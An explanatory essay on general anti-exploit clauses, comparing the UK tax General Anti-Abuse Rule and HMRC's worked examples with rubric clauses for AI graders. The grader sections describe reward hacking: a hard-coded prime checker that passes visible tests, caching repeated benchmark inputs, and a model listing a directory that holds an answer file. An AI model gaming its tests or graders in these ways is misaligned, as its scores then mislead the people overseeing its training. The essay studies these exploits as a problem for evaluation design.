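# Worked examples and advisory guidance for applying general anti-exploit clauses

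## Why general anti-exploit clauses need examples

A general anti-exploit clause forbids gaming other rules without listing the forbidden methods. The best-known ones come from tax law. The United Kingdom has had one since 2013, the General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR), which lets the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), cancel the tax advantage of abusive arrangements. AI developers have started to write similar clauses for language models that score other models' work, which forbid rewarding work that merely games the scoring. A clause like this can be a single sentence, and somebody still has to decide which cases it covers. They can get help from worked examples, which are described cases published with a verdict and the reasons for it, and from reasoned opinions on real cases as they arise.

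### What a list of forbidden methods misses

The obvious alternative is to name each trick and ban it. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) describes a capital gains tax scheme that Parliament blocked in this way in 2003. UK owners get relief from the tax when they sell their main home, but not when they sell a second one. So an owner would move a second home into a trust without triggering tax at that point. The trustees let a beneficiary live there as a main residence, then transferred the house back to the owner and claimed the main-home relief. The owner now held the same house at its current market value, and the taxable gain had disappeared. To avoid inheritance tax, people domiciled in the UK bought interests in trusts that foreigners had set up, hoping to pick up the foreigners' exemptions. Parliament has passed a series of measures against this since 2005, and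 the guidance still allows for the possibility that people will find ways round them.

In December 2010 the government asked Graham Aaronson QC, a tax barrister, to study whether a general rule could do better. Tax Journal reported that Aaronson concluded specific rules could not deal with some of the most egregious schemes, even with purposive reading of statutes and compulsory disclosure. But a broad general rule carried a real risk of undermining responsible tax planning, so Aaronson recommended a narrow one. According to Hansard (2011), the minister who had commissioned the study hoped for defences that would reduce the need to change the law whenever an avoidance risk appeared.

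Unlike a general clause, a list lets people check their plans in advance. *The UK's General Anti-Abuse Rule*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes working out whether arrangements are abusive as the most difficult part of applying the GAAR. Routine tax planning is safe, but there are many grey areas, and HMRC offers no procedure for clearing a plan under the GAAR beforehand. An unsure taxpayer can do little more than write a note on the tax return. For arrangements entered into since September 2016, the penalty for guessing wrong is 60% of the cancelled tax advantage.

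### The GAAR test

The *Finance Act 2013* sets two tests, the first easy to meet and the second hard. HMRC must first show that there are "tax arrangements". An arrangement can be almost anything, including an informal understanding or a series of transactions. Under section 207(1), it is a tax arrangement if it would be reasonable to conclude, in all the circumstances, that obtaining a tax advantage was its main purpose or one of its main purposes. The taxpayer's private intentions do not matter. HMRC says that even changing a company's accounting date could qualify if the company did it to benefit from transitional rules.

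The GAAR applies only to tax arrangements that are "abusive", and that standard is hard to meet. Under section 207(2), arrangements are abusive if entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable ...", judged against the tax rules that bear on them. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The judge decides whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable, rather than whether it was reasonable. If a judge finds a scheme distasteful but accepts that a sensible, informed person might defend it, the scheme is not abusive and the GAAR does not apply.

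This gives the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt, but less than the wording suggests, because HMRC's guidance excludes some opinions. The view that all taxation is theft does not count as reasonable, however sincerely held. Neither does the much more common view that Parliament's drafters are responsible for getting the law right and that nobody does wrong by exploiting their mistakes, even when eminent lawyers or accountants hold it. This is defensible, because a rule against exploiting loopholes could hardly work if "loopholes are fair game" were a complete answer. But part of the argument is then about whose opinion counts rather than whether the scheme was reasonable.

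Section 207(2) directs the reader to all the circumstances, and names three questions in particular:

- **Are the results consistent with the principles behind the tax provisions, stated or implied, and with their policy objectives?** HMRC gives the case of a company with losses that "sells" them to an unconnected, profitable company through complex transactions, when specific rules exist to stop exactly that.
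- **Do the means involve contrived or abnormal steps?** A group of companies might briefly transfer 26% of the shares in one member to an outsider, so that for a short time the law no longer treats them as a group.
- **Is the arrangement intended to exploit shortcomings in the provisions?** Transitional rules between an old tax regime and a new one might accidentally let a taxpayer create a tax loss with no economic loss behind it.

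The Act gives these questions no weights and no order. HMRC's guidance says that where the policy behind a provision is unclear, the enquiry shifts towards whether the steps are contrived and whether they exploit shortcomings in the rules. Even an obviously contrived step does not prove abuse. A straightforward transaction would sometimes trigger tax on more than the real economic gain, and a taxpayer who takes odd-looking steps to get round such a "bear trap" is not generally acting abusively.

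Section 207(4) adds three possible signs of abuse. Taxable income or gains may be significantly smaller than economic income or gains, deductions or losses may be significantly larger than the economic ones, or the taxpayer may claim back tax that nobody has paid or is likely to pay. Each counts only if it is reasonable to assume that it was not the anticipated result when the tax provisions became law. For example, a tax relief for new equipment may be designed to allow a deduction much larger than the year's depreciation, so claiming that deduction is not a sign of abuse.

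Under section 207(5), one sign that arrangements are not abusive is that they follow an established practice which HMRC had indicated it accepted at the time. A clear statement in an HMRC manual carries considerable weight, but a grudging admission that the drafting could not stop a certain scheme carries little or none. Under section 207(6), the listed signs are not exhaustive.

The Act goes far beyond a bare ban on abuse, but it still leaves most of the judgement to the reader. For example, it does not define "contrived" or "abnormal". HMRC's guidance therefore includes worked examples, and the Advisory Panel, a body of independent experts, gives opinions. Courts must take both into account.

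### Graders, rubrics and exploits

The AI version of the problem arises when developers train a model on tasks that have no single checkable answer. A grader, which is a language model that scores another model's work, applies a set of written criteria called a rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of training methods, prints part of a rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. A response earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7, 9 points for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 points for noting that people should report pH together with the temperature. If those were the only criteria, a response that met the first and last would score 14 out of 23, or about 0.61. Although the grader returns only true or false for each criterion, its instructions still have to specify that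 when a criterion contains "such as", the response need not include every item that follows.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such verdicts become a training signal. The grader gives each response a list of yes-or-no verdicts. The training program adds up the weights of the good features that are present and the bad features that are absent, then divides by the total weight to get a reward between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward responses more likely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers, but notes that the rubric is only a proxy for quality, and that a model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit the difference between the two.

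An exploit, or reward hack, is work that earns a high score without doing what the task was for. Suppose a coding task calls for a function that tells whether a number is prime, and the visible tests try 7, 10 and 13. A program that answers "yes" to 7 and 13 and "no" to everything else passes all three tests but wrongly rejects 11. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) classifies this as special-casing, one of six categories of exploit in its set of tasks for models that can run code and read files.

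Rubrics fail in the same way as lists of banned tax schemes. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names the right capital city, so that a response with a second factual error still gets full marks. A developer could keep adding criteria. Or the developer could add a general clause, such as this one, written here purely as an illustration:

> Give no credit for work that raises its score by exploiting how the task is checked instead of doing what the task was for.

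The prime-number program clearly breaks this clause. Other work is harder to judge. Suppose a model has to speed up a slow function, and a benchmark times the result. The model notices that the benchmark keeps calling the function with the same few inputs, and adds a cache, which stores each answer and returns it when the input repeats. Caching is ordinary engineering, and real users may well repeat their inputs too. But if they don't, the whole measured gain comes from a quirk of the benchmark.

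Another borderline case comes from real runs of Thaman's tasks, some of which leave an answer file meant only for the scoring program within the model's reach. In a few runs, a model listed a directory but didn't use what the listing revealed. The automatic classifier flagged these runs as exploits, but Thaman reviewed them manually and counted them as borderline false alarms. A stricter reviewer might say that a model with an honest method shouldn't have looked around, while a more lenient one would answer that most programmers begin by listing the files.

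By default, the GAAR treats conduct as not abusive if reasonable people could defend it, so both the cache and the directory listing would probably pass. The one-sentence clause has no such default, so one grader may give the benefit of the doubt and another may not, and both can claim to have followed it.

### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is how closely graders agree with each other, or one grader agrees with itself on repeated runs. Accuracy is how closely a grader's verdicts match those of qualified people or a known correct label. A worked example with the verdict "a cache like this one is acceptable" should improve consistency, because every grader reads the same answer. It improves accuracy only if the answer is right and graders apply it to the right cases.

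The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases on which two graders agree, but it overstates their consistency when exploits are rare. Two graders who each flag 5% of solutions at random will agree about 90% of the time, nearly always because both pass the same work. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of graders, even when some verdicts are missing.

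Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of solutions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four solutions make six pairs, so if two graders' rankings differ only by one swapped pair of neighbours, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau measures consistency when both rankings come from graders, and accuracy when one of them comes from an expert.

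F1 measures how accurately a grader identifies a category, here exploits. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged solutions that are exploits, and recall, the share of exploits that the grader flags. The harmonic mean is low if either is low, so a grader cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant case. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

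An invented example shows how far these measures can come apart. Three graders look at ten solutions, of which four are exploits and six are honest. All three give exactly the same verdicts:

| Correct label | Flagged by all three | Passed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 3 |
| Honest | 2 | 4 |

The three graders agree perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 1, but each is wrong on five of the ten solutions. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4, and F1 is about 0.29. Perhaps the graders share a habit of flagging anything with a long look-up table and missing everything subtler. Adding another grader with the same habit would not reveal the problem.

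Shared errors are also especially harmful in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias part of the score instead of the quality part. Noise tends to average out over thousands of responses, but a bias remains and a model can learn it. Guidance that makes graders more consistent by removing noise is therefore welcome, but a model can still exploit any bias it leaves in place.

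Accuracy is hard to measure because somebody must supply the correct labels. Mahmoud and colleagues check their training graders against a panel of three stronger models, which they describe as a better reference rather than the truth. The panel's members reach a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100 against human graders, roughly as well as human graders match each other.

### Three sources of drift

Drift occurs when a clause's guidance no longer fits the cases it meets, and new exploits are one cause. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the model adapts to it, and that rubrics written before training can miss failure patterns that emerge only during training. Thaman warns that the rules for spotting exploits may not catch new strategies from future models. Tax guidance has the same weakness in principle, because the people who design schemes can read the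 published examples too.

Changes to the underlying rules can also alter the verdict on an arrangement, so two identical arrangements can deserve different verdicts because of their dates. When Parliament amends a tax provision to block a scheme, the amendment can clarify a previously obscure policy, and HMRC treats later attempts to get round it as contrary to that policy. HMRC can also withdraw its acceptance of a practice, which then counts for less in later arrangements. The taxes that the GAAR covers have changed too. Parliament added two top-up taxes on large companies at the end of 2023 and removed diverted profits tax for accounting periods from January 2026, but the current edition of the worked examples dates from September 2020, according to HMRC's *Tax avoidance* page. A coding benchmark can change just as abruptly. If its designers start to vary the inputs, the argument about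 the cache no longer applies.

The last source is a shift in how the grader interprets the guidance, even when the words and cases stay the same, which can happen whenever a developer replaces one grader model with another. On the same medical responses and criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched the majority of their reference panel on 83% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. A developer who switched from one to the other would change many verdicts without editing the rubric, and would notice only by running old cases with known answers through the new grader.

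## HMRC's worked examples of abusive and acceptable tax planning

HMRC publishes its guidance on the GAAR in five parts, and Part D contains the worked examples. Each one describes a piece of tax planning, often a real scheme, and explains whether HMRC would treat it as abusive. HMRC expects clearly abusive and clearly acceptable arrangements to be easy to recognise, and hopes the examples will help readers judge the ones in between.

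### Who writes the examples and who has to read them

HMRC drafts the examples and the Advisory Panel approves them. Some tax advisers had asked for guidance wholly independent of HMRC, because it is a party to every GAAR dispute, but they didn't get it. Macfarlanes' *The GAAR*, a December 2012 article by the lawyers Ashley Greenbank and Nigel Doran, called the Panel's role important but passive, since HMRC would initiate all the drafting and revising. HMRC gave up its planned seat on the Panel. According to the Panel's web page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, HMRC still makes the appointments, and the commissioners who run it appoint the chair, who then leads the recruitment of the other members.

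The first panel seems to have helped shape HMRC's guidance as well as approve it. Its interim chair was Graham Aaronson, whose study had proposed the GAAR. According to panel member Bill Dodwell, of the accountancy firm Deloitte, the text the panel approved in April 2013 differed substantially from HMRC's draft of the previous December. Two days after the guidance took effect, the Treasury minister David Gauke thanked the panel in the Commons and credited it with producing the guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Finance (No. 2) Bill Debate*, 2013).

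The Panel's approval gives the examples legal weight. Under section 211(2) of the Finance Act 2013, a court or tribunal deciding a GAAR question must take into account the guidance that the Panel had approved when the taxpayer entered into the arrangements, but does not have to follow that guidance. Dodwell points out that the Panel is not a judicial body and that a tribunal can overrule the guidance, though this should be rare. Part E, which covers procedure, does not have this status because the Panel reviewed it without approving it.

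Section 211(2) requires a court to consider the guidance that was in place when the arrangements were entered into, so a court judging a scheme from early 2014 has to consider the 2013 edition. It doesn't have to consider examples that HMRC wrote later. HMRC keeps the earlier editions online for people with older arrangements.

HMRC's "acceptable" verdicts also deserve more trust than its "abusive" ones, because they are concessions by the side that collects the tax. A taxpayer can rely on them fairly heavily. An "abusive" verdict is one party's view, although independent experts have endorsed it, and HMRC often words its conclusions accordingly, stating what it "would seek" to do.

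### Seven categories and a common layout

Before the examples themselves, HMRC sorts tax planning into seven categories. They run roughly from the safest to the most dangerous:

| Category | Illustration | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intended legislative choice | Giving assets to children to reduce a later inheritance tax bill | Acceptable |
| Established practice | Wording the loan notes that pay for a company so that they get a particular capital gains treatment | Acceptable |
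| Precise rules or boundaries set by law | Taking a 10-year lease with an option to renew, because a 20-year lease would carry more tax | Acceptable without contrivance |
| Standard planning with some artificiality | Timing payments from an offshore trust, with or without extra steps | Either |
| Transactions clearly against the spirit of the law | A novel way of paying employees | Potentially or certainly abusive |
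| Exploiting a gap in a law meant to stop some activity | Getting employees pension rights above the statutory limits | Abusive |
| Contrived arrangements whose tax result is at odds with their legal effect and economic substance | Cutting the paper value of loan notes by 97% for a month to claim a tax loss | Abusive |

With the sixth category, HMRC is trying to end what it calls "the game of legislative catch-up", in which Parliament blocks a scheme and advisers design a way round the block. If a targeted rule clearly exists to stop something, HMRC wants people to treat the rule as a "keep off the grass" sign, even if they find gaps in its wording.

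The list has an obvious weakness as a way of sorting transactions, because several categories assume the judgement they are supposed to help with. Someone who can tell that a transaction is clearly against the spirit of the law doesn't need a category for it. The safe categories are also qualified. A taxpayer who meets a precise statutory condition is on the right side of the line only if "there is no contrivance" in how they did it, and the Act doesn't define contrivance. HMRC presents the categories as illustrative only and accepts that they overlap. For example, it places *Mayes*, a court case about a life insurance scheme, in the fifth category but says it would fit the seventh just as well.

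The examples share a layout, which helps a reader more than the categories do. HMRC first gives the background, then describes the arrangements and lists the relevant tax provisions. It then sets out the taxpayer's own analysis of why the plan works under the letter of the law. The last part is HMRC's GAAR analysis, which goes through the questions in section 207 under separate headings and ends with a conclusion, sometimes followed by the adjustment HMRC would make to cancel the advantage.

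HMRC sensibly puts the taxpayer's argument first, because an abusive scheme usually does work under the letter of the law, and the reader has to see why that isn't enough. HMRC also simplifies the cases so that only abuse is in question. It assumes that the plan counts as a tax arrangement in every example except D18, and it leaves aside any challenge it could make under other tax rules. In its analyses of D20 and D21, the two offshore trust examples, HMRC skips one of its standard questions, which covers the signs of abuse in section 207(4).

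### Two ways to empty an offshore trust

D20 and D21 come closest in Part D to a contrast pair, meaning two worked examples that differ only in the feature that changes the verdict. Both depend on how the UK taxes people who receive money or property from certain trusts abroad.

When such a trust makes a capital gain, the gain goes into a pool, and UK beneficiaries pay no tax on it until the trustees pay out capital. The law then matches each payment with gains in the pool, starting with those from the same tax year and working back. If the trustees make several payments in one year, the recipients share the gains in proportion to the amounts they received. Payments to people living abroad also use up gains, even though those people pay no UK capital gains tax. This is usually called "washing out" gains.

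In D20, HMRC describes trustees who want to wind up a trust worth £4m, with £2.5m of gains in the pool. There are four beneficiaries, two in the UK and two abroad, and each will get £1m. The trustees have to decide only when to pay whom:

| Order of payment | Gains on which each UK beneficiary pays tax | Total taxed in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in year 1 | £625,000 | £1.25m |
| UK beneficiaries in year 1, the others in year 2 | £1m | £2m |
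| Non-UK beneficiaries in year 1, the others in year 2 | £250,000 | £0.5m |

In the first row, four people share £2.5m of gains equally. In the last, the £2m that goes abroad in year 1 washes out £2m of gains, and the two UK beneficiaries share the £500,000 that is left. (For the middle row, HMRC's text has no gains at all going to the beneficiaries abroad, when by the same arithmetic £500,000 should be left over for them. They would pay no tax on it either way.)

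The trustees choose the last option, and HMRC accepts it. They could achieve the same thing in three ways, and they didn't have to pick the one that raises the most tax, or even the middle one. Parliament chose a matching rule that sometimes helps UK beneficiaries and sometimes hurts them, so HMRC doesn't regard the result as a shortcoming in the law. Its one condition is that the payments abroad must really be for the people who receive them, so it wouldn't accept the arrangement if they then passed the cash back to the UK beneficiaries.

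In example D21, Mrs X lives abroad and her son lives in the UK, in a £10m house owned by an offshore company, which is owned by a trust. The gains total £4m, half on the house and half on the company. The trustees want to close the company to escape a yearly tax on homes held in this way, and the family wants the son to own the house. If the trustees transfer it to him, he pays capital gains tax on the whole £4m.

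Instead, in year 1 the settlor, the person who put the assets into the trust, adds £4m in cash. In the same year the trust closes the company, which brings the £4m of gains into the pool, and then pays the £4m of cash back to the settlor. Because she lives abroad, that payment removes the gains from the pool without any tax. In year 2, with the pool empty, the trustees give the son the house.

HMRC would apply the GAAR here, ignore the cash going in and coming out, and tax the son as if he had simply received the house.

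Both families use the matching rule in the same way, paying someone abroad first so that fewer gains, or none, remain in the pool when the person in the UK is paid. HMRC reaches a different verdict on D21 because of the settlor's £4m round trip. She gets her own money back, as she always expected to, and HMRC objects that the family intended these transactions to have no economic consequences. In D20, two people abroad each end up with £1m they didn't have before.

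HMRC also says that "the same issues would not arise" if the settlor had made a real gift and the trustees had later decided independently to pay the cash to other beneficiaries.

This variation helps, but it changes two facts: who receives the cash, and whether the parties agreed on the payment beforehand. Suppose instead that the settlor and the trustees agree from the start that the £4m will go to a daughter who also lives abroad. The settlor gives up the money, so the gift has economic consequences. But she adds it to the trust under a pre-arranged plan whose purpose is to wash out gains. A taxpayer could argue from D20 that planning the order of payments is harmless. HMRC could reply that the D20 trustees were paying out money already in the trust, whereas this cash came in only to help the son avoid tax. Neither example settles the matter. A second variation that changed only one of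 the two facts would have helped more than another pair of examples from a different tax.

### An extreme case that passes

D18 covers the capital gains tax relief on main homes, which lets sellers put the full proceeds into their next home. The example involves no abuse. Someone with two or more residences has two years from acquiring a new residence to choose which one counts as the main home, and the choice doesn't have to match how the person lives.

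In HMRC's first example, H lives in Manchester for ten months of the year and spends the other two in a holiday home in Cornwall. Property prices in Cornwall are rising, so H chooses the Cornwall house as the main residence, sells it four years later and pays no tax on a large gain. HMRC calls this entirely uncontroversial and warns readers not to infer that it is close to being abusive.

R's case looks much worse. R is extremely wealthy and resident abroad for tax, and she spends seven months a year in the UK. In month 1 she buys a London flat and elects it as her main residence. She buys a country house in Surrey in month 5, another in Derbyshire in month 7 and a Scottish estate in month 12, and moves the election each time. In month 20 she replaces the flat with a larger house in Chelsea and moves the election again. She sells the two country houses in month 22, and by month 26 she has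 sold everything she owned in the UK.

R pays no capital gains tax on any of it because, under the law in the example, the last 18 months of ownership automatically qualify for relief once a property has been the main residence. She owned the flat the longest, for about 19 months. It was her elected main residence for the first four, so those months and the last 18 cover the whole period. She kept none of the other properties for longer than 17 months.

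HMRC reaches the same verdict as for H. Parliament lets people with several residences choose and puts no limit on how often they may change their choice, and HMRC had already accepted repeated elections. R also used all the houses, spending her weeks in London, her weekends in the country and her holidays in Scotland.

R's case shows that the number of elections, the speed of the sales and the size of the saving do not by themselves make this kind of planning abusive. It also covers everyone who does the same thing on a smaller scale. If HMRC had published only H's case, a cautious reader might have concluded that one election is fine and five in under two years are abusive. Examples of abuse only show what to catch, so someone who learns the clause entirely from them may start to flag anything that looks clever.

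R's case is a less certain guide beyond main homes. Her planning is acceptable because Parliament offered an open choice and she used it as offered. Repetition could still count against a taxpayer under a provision without such a choice.

### What HMRC declines to promise

HMRC warns that the context in each example is inevitably incomplete and that no single factor is conclusive, so each verdict rests on the facts taken together. The same steps could deserve a different verdict in other circumstances. For instance, the GAAR might not apply if a regulator had forced the taxpayer into an apparently egregious arrangement. An attempt to work around a change in the law might be abusive because a minister had just clearly stated the purpose of the change.

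Example D19, also on capital gains, supports this. Mr Jones owns shares with a large untaxed gain. In January he and his wife learn that she is terminally ill, and in February he gives her the shares, knowing that her will leaves them back to him. She dies in June. He inherits the shares at their current market value, so the earlier gain is no longer taxable. HMRC accepts that the main purpose was to obtain a tax advantage, but concludes that the GAAR would not apply. It would take the same view if he had made the gift on the day of her death, provided she had full mental capacity and the gift was complete.

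The shares in D19 go out and come back, much like the settlor's £4m in D21, so a round trip can't be enough by itself to make an arrangement abusive. HMRC treats Mr Jones differently because the law deliberately lets spouses transfer assets without tax, such gifts are normal between them, and HMRC's own manuals already explain the tax treatment. Mrs Jones also chose for herself where to leave the shares. A reader who had seen only D21 could easily have misjudged D19.

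HMRC doesn't always follow its own caution. In the introduction to the examples, it writes that "the GAAR will apply" if a taxpayer sets out to exploit a loophole in a targeted anti-avoidance rule and gets a clearly unintended benefit, which reads very much as if a single consideration settles the case.

HMRC also stresses that an example is not blanket approval of similar transactions. An arrangement that isn't abusive under the GAAR may still fail under a narrower tax rule. The bigger problem for anyone relying on the examples is that each case depends on its own facts, and the examples supply facts that would be disputed in practice. In D21, the reader knows that the settlor expected her cash back. In a real dispute she might well deny it, and the two sides would argue about whether the trustees had really made up their own minds.

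### What tax advisers made of them

HMRC's December 2012 draft guidance got a mixed reception. The Chartered Institute of Taxation called the publication of examples "very constructive", according to Tax Journal's *HMRC guidance published for consultation*. In Out-Law's *Introduction of tax general anti abuse rule (GAAR) delayed for several months*, Heather Self of Pinsent Masons was glad to see practical examples but found many of them "complex and contrived". Self wanted more examples of normal tax planning to help show where the boundary lay.

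Greenbank and Doran, in the Macfarlanes article, went further and argued that neither the abusive nor the acceptable draft examples showed advisers which forms of responsible planning the GAAR would not affect. The examples that HMRC called abusive were all highly egregious, and most would have failed anyway, either on technical grounds or because courts already looked at the purpose of tax law when they judged a series of artificial steps. The examples that HMRC called acceptable were innocuous.

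Part of this argument depends on a disputed reading of the Act. Greenbank and Doran held that tax avoidance, properly defined, means acting against Parliament's intention. On that view the acceptable examples fail the first test, which is whether something is a tax arrangement at all, so the question of reasonableness never arises. HMRC takes the first test to cover anything with a tax advantage as a main purpose, which is closer to the wording of section 207(1). On its reading, the acceptable examples do test reasonableness. The other part of the criticism doesn't depend on Greenbank and Doran's definition. Examples drawn only from the two ends of the range leave out the cases people most need help with.

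A House of Lords committee heard similar complaints. Its chair, Lord MacGregor, recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Finance Bill Debate* (2013) that witnesses had found the draft far from acceptable. The committee had asked for as many up-to-date examples as possible on both sides of the boundary. The final guidance was very different, with twice as many examples, including more on inheritance tax. According to the Parallel Parliament record, Gauke, speaking for the government, told the Commons that the guidance would help taxpayers know where they stood, and that the examples showed how to apply terms such as "contrived" and "abusive" to specific cases.

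Writing in Tax Journal just after the final text appeared, Bradley Phillips and Sara Stewart (2013) thought that, with the larger set of examples, anyone planning something identical or almost identical to one of them could be certain how HMRC would seek to apply the GAAR. For anything else, they thought the principles offered a useful framework but the central question was "still not clear cut", above all for new kinds of transaction with no established practice. They expected many advisers to struggle to give clients the definitive opinions they wanted. Dodwell, who had helped to approve the text, was only a little more confident, and found the examples harder to follow than the main guidance but hoped they would help advisers with the boundary between abusive and acceptable planning.

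These assessments are compatible with Gauke's, since an example can settle the case it describes without settling similar ones. The draft's critics were also partly right about the final version. D21 is closer to ordinary planning than many of the abusive schemes, because it starts with a family that wants to hand over a house. But its £4m round trip is blatant, and the published examples don't settle the more doubtful case of giving the money to a daughter abroad.

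### Upkeep since 2013

The 2013 edition had 32 numbered examples about particular taxes and four about the GAAR's starting date, going by the contents list in HMRC (2013). (Dodwell makes it 33 and four. Phillips and Stewart make it 41, probably because the last example is D41, but the numbering includes four introductory sections.)

HMRC has made only one major revision to the examples, with effect from January 2015. *Part D Notes on amendments to 15 April 2013 GAAR guidance* (2015) lists every change and gives reasons for many of them. HMRC added one example, D25A, about arrangements to avoid the rules on pay that reaches employees through third parties. It deleted another, D36, about a partnership that held property through a trust. New tax rules had blocked that scheme, and a neighbouring example illustrated the same point. HMRC wisely stated in writing that it still considered the scheme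 abusive, because a reader who noticed only the deletion might have thought it had changed its mind.

The most interesting changes in 2015 turned two acceptable examples into harder cases. In D17, a landowner has agreed a sale when the government announces a cut in capital gains tax from 6 April. In the original version, the owner waited until after the cut to sign the binding contract. In the new version, the owner renegotiates a deal that was due to complete on 1 January and lets the buyer occupy the property rent-free in the meantime. In D16, the owners of a company sell it for cash and loan notes. The notes include an option to take repayment in a foreign currency, which secures a particular tax treatment. HMRC added an exchange rate limit to the example that made it extremely unlikely that anyone would use the option.

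HMRC rewrote the facts of D17 to make clear that they include a contrived or abnormal step, and in D16 it changed its answer on contrived steps from "no" to "yes". It left both verdicts unchanged. The landowner still pays the tax rate in force when the contract is made, and HMRC had long accepted currency options of this kind. Mark Middleditch (2015) of the law firm Allen & Overy described the wider revision as mostly superficial "spring cleaning" but thought the changes to the examples worth noting. The changes partly answer the complaint that the acceptable examples were too innocent, since the two examples now describe planning that HMRC itself considers contrived but still accepts. A reader can see that the added contrivance in D16 doesn't change the verdict only by comparing the two editions.

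Since then HMRC has mostly added warnings. In its *Part D notes on amendments to 30 January 2015 GAAR guidance* (2017), HMRC said there had been no substantive review of the examples. It added a note to two of them, D6 on late-paid interest and D26 on a type of inheritance tax trust, that the law had changed. The same arrangements would now have a different outcome, and HMRC kept the examples only to show the underlying principles. It also dropped one illustration of established practice, a way of letting shareholders choose between income and capital, because Parliament had removed the tax advantage.

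This ageing matters more for some examples than for others. D21 would still be useful after many changes to the details of trust taxation, because it is about money that goes round in a circle. Other verdicts depend more on the policy behind one provision, which section 207(2) lists first among the things to consider. When Parliament replaces that provision, a reader has to learn the old law to follow the example and then work out whether the reasoning applies to the new provision.

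HMRC's next updates barely changed the examples in Part D. It made no changes to that part in March 2018, according to its *Parts A to C notes on amendments to 31 March 2017 GAAR* (2018), and two in September 2020, according to its *Part D notes on amendments to 31 March 2017 GAAR guidance* (2020). One of the two was a fuller warning that some of the legislation behind the examples had changed and that every example except D25A dated from April 2013. HMRC updated the other four parts in July 2021 but did not change Part D, according to Tax Journal's *HMRC updates GAAR guidance* (2021).

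In April 2022, the accountants' institute ICAEW (2022) advertised for new Panel members and told applicants to expect proposed changes to the guidance over the next three years. But HMRC still lists the September 2020 text of Part D as the latest version.

The other change in 2020 was a new paragraph referring readers to the Advisory Panel's published opinions for further examples of what the Panel has and has not found reasonable. HMRC added a caution that the three-member sub-panels who write the opinions don't consider every part of the GAAR test. Unlike most of Part D, the opinions deal with schemes that people used after the GAAR came into force.

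## Pay in gold and other substitutes for wages

Most of the Advisory Panel's published opinions concern schemes to get money to people who work for a company without paying the tax due on wages. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) put the share at 80% or more of the 19 opinions published by June 2022. The people who benefit are usually directors who also own the company. Because the schemes' aim hardly changes, these cases make it fairly easy to see how the Panel works and how much a later opinion adds to the first.

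### How a case reaches the Panel

HMRC can't make a final adjustment or charge a penalty under the GAAR until the Panel has given an opinion (Tax Journal, *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions*, 2017). HMRC sets out the steps in Part E of its guidance. A senior officer first sends the taxpayer a notice describing the arrangements and the tax advantage, why the officer considers the arrangements abusive, and the adjustments HMRC proposes. The taxpayer has 45 days to reply in writing. For arrangements since mid-September 2016, the taxpayer can instead give up the advantage within about 75 days of the notice and avoid both the Panel and the GAAR penalty. If the taxpayer neither gives up the advantage nor persuades the officer, the officer refers the case to the Panel.

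The taxpayer then has 21 days to write to the Panel directly. HMRC may comment on this letter only if the taxpayer didn't reply to the original notice. Without that exception, a taxpayer could hold back every argument until HMRC had lost its chance to answer.

The Panel has six members, including its chair, who picks three of them as a sub-panel for each case. The three work from written material and can ask either side for more, but can't require it. They may conclude that entering into and carrying out the arrangements was a reasonable course of action, that it was not, or that they have too little information to say. If they disagree, they write two or three separate opinions.

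The sub-panel doesn't settle disputed facts or decide whether the scheme works under ordinary tax law. It has to assume that the arrangements are tax arrangements, so a taxpayer who denies having had a tax purpose must take that argument to a tribunal. It also applies only half of the double reasonableness test, which Drysdale, in *Dirty dozen*, a review of the first twelve opinions, calls a "single reasonableness" question. The members decide whether the arrangement was reasonable, whereas a court has to decide whether anyone could reasonably think so. In principle, a taxpayer could lose before the Panel and still win in court by showing that the three experts hold only one of several reasonable views. That would be hard after a unanimous opinion, because the tribunal must take the opinion into account, though it doesn't have to follow it.

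HMRC makes the final decision after reading the opinion. It can go ahead even if the Panel found the arrangements reasonable, though its guidance calls for careful thought and strong internal checks in that case. The taxpayer can appeal against the resulting adjustments. HMRC then publishes an anonymised version of the opinion, but only if it can protect the taxpayer's confidentiality, so the public record may be incomplete.

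### The gold bullion scheme

The first case to go through this procedure led to the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice originally issued on 18 July 2017* (2017). A company wanted to reward its two directors, Mr X and Mrs Y, who between them owned it. Each was to get about £150,000 in a form that wouldn't count as pay. In September 2014 they took these steps:

1. The company funded the purchase of about £300,000 of gold for the directors, and owed the gold supplier the price.
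2. The directors sold the gold immediately.
3. The directors paid the supplier what the company owed. In return, the company credited their loan accounts, which record what a company and its directors owe each other. The company now owed them about £300,000.
4. The directors promised to pay at least the price of the gold, adjusted for inflation, to an employee benefit trust at some time in the future. The company had set up this trust for its employees.

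The company was now about £300,000 worse off. The directors had about £300,000 to use and owed a similar sum to a trust from which they might benefit.

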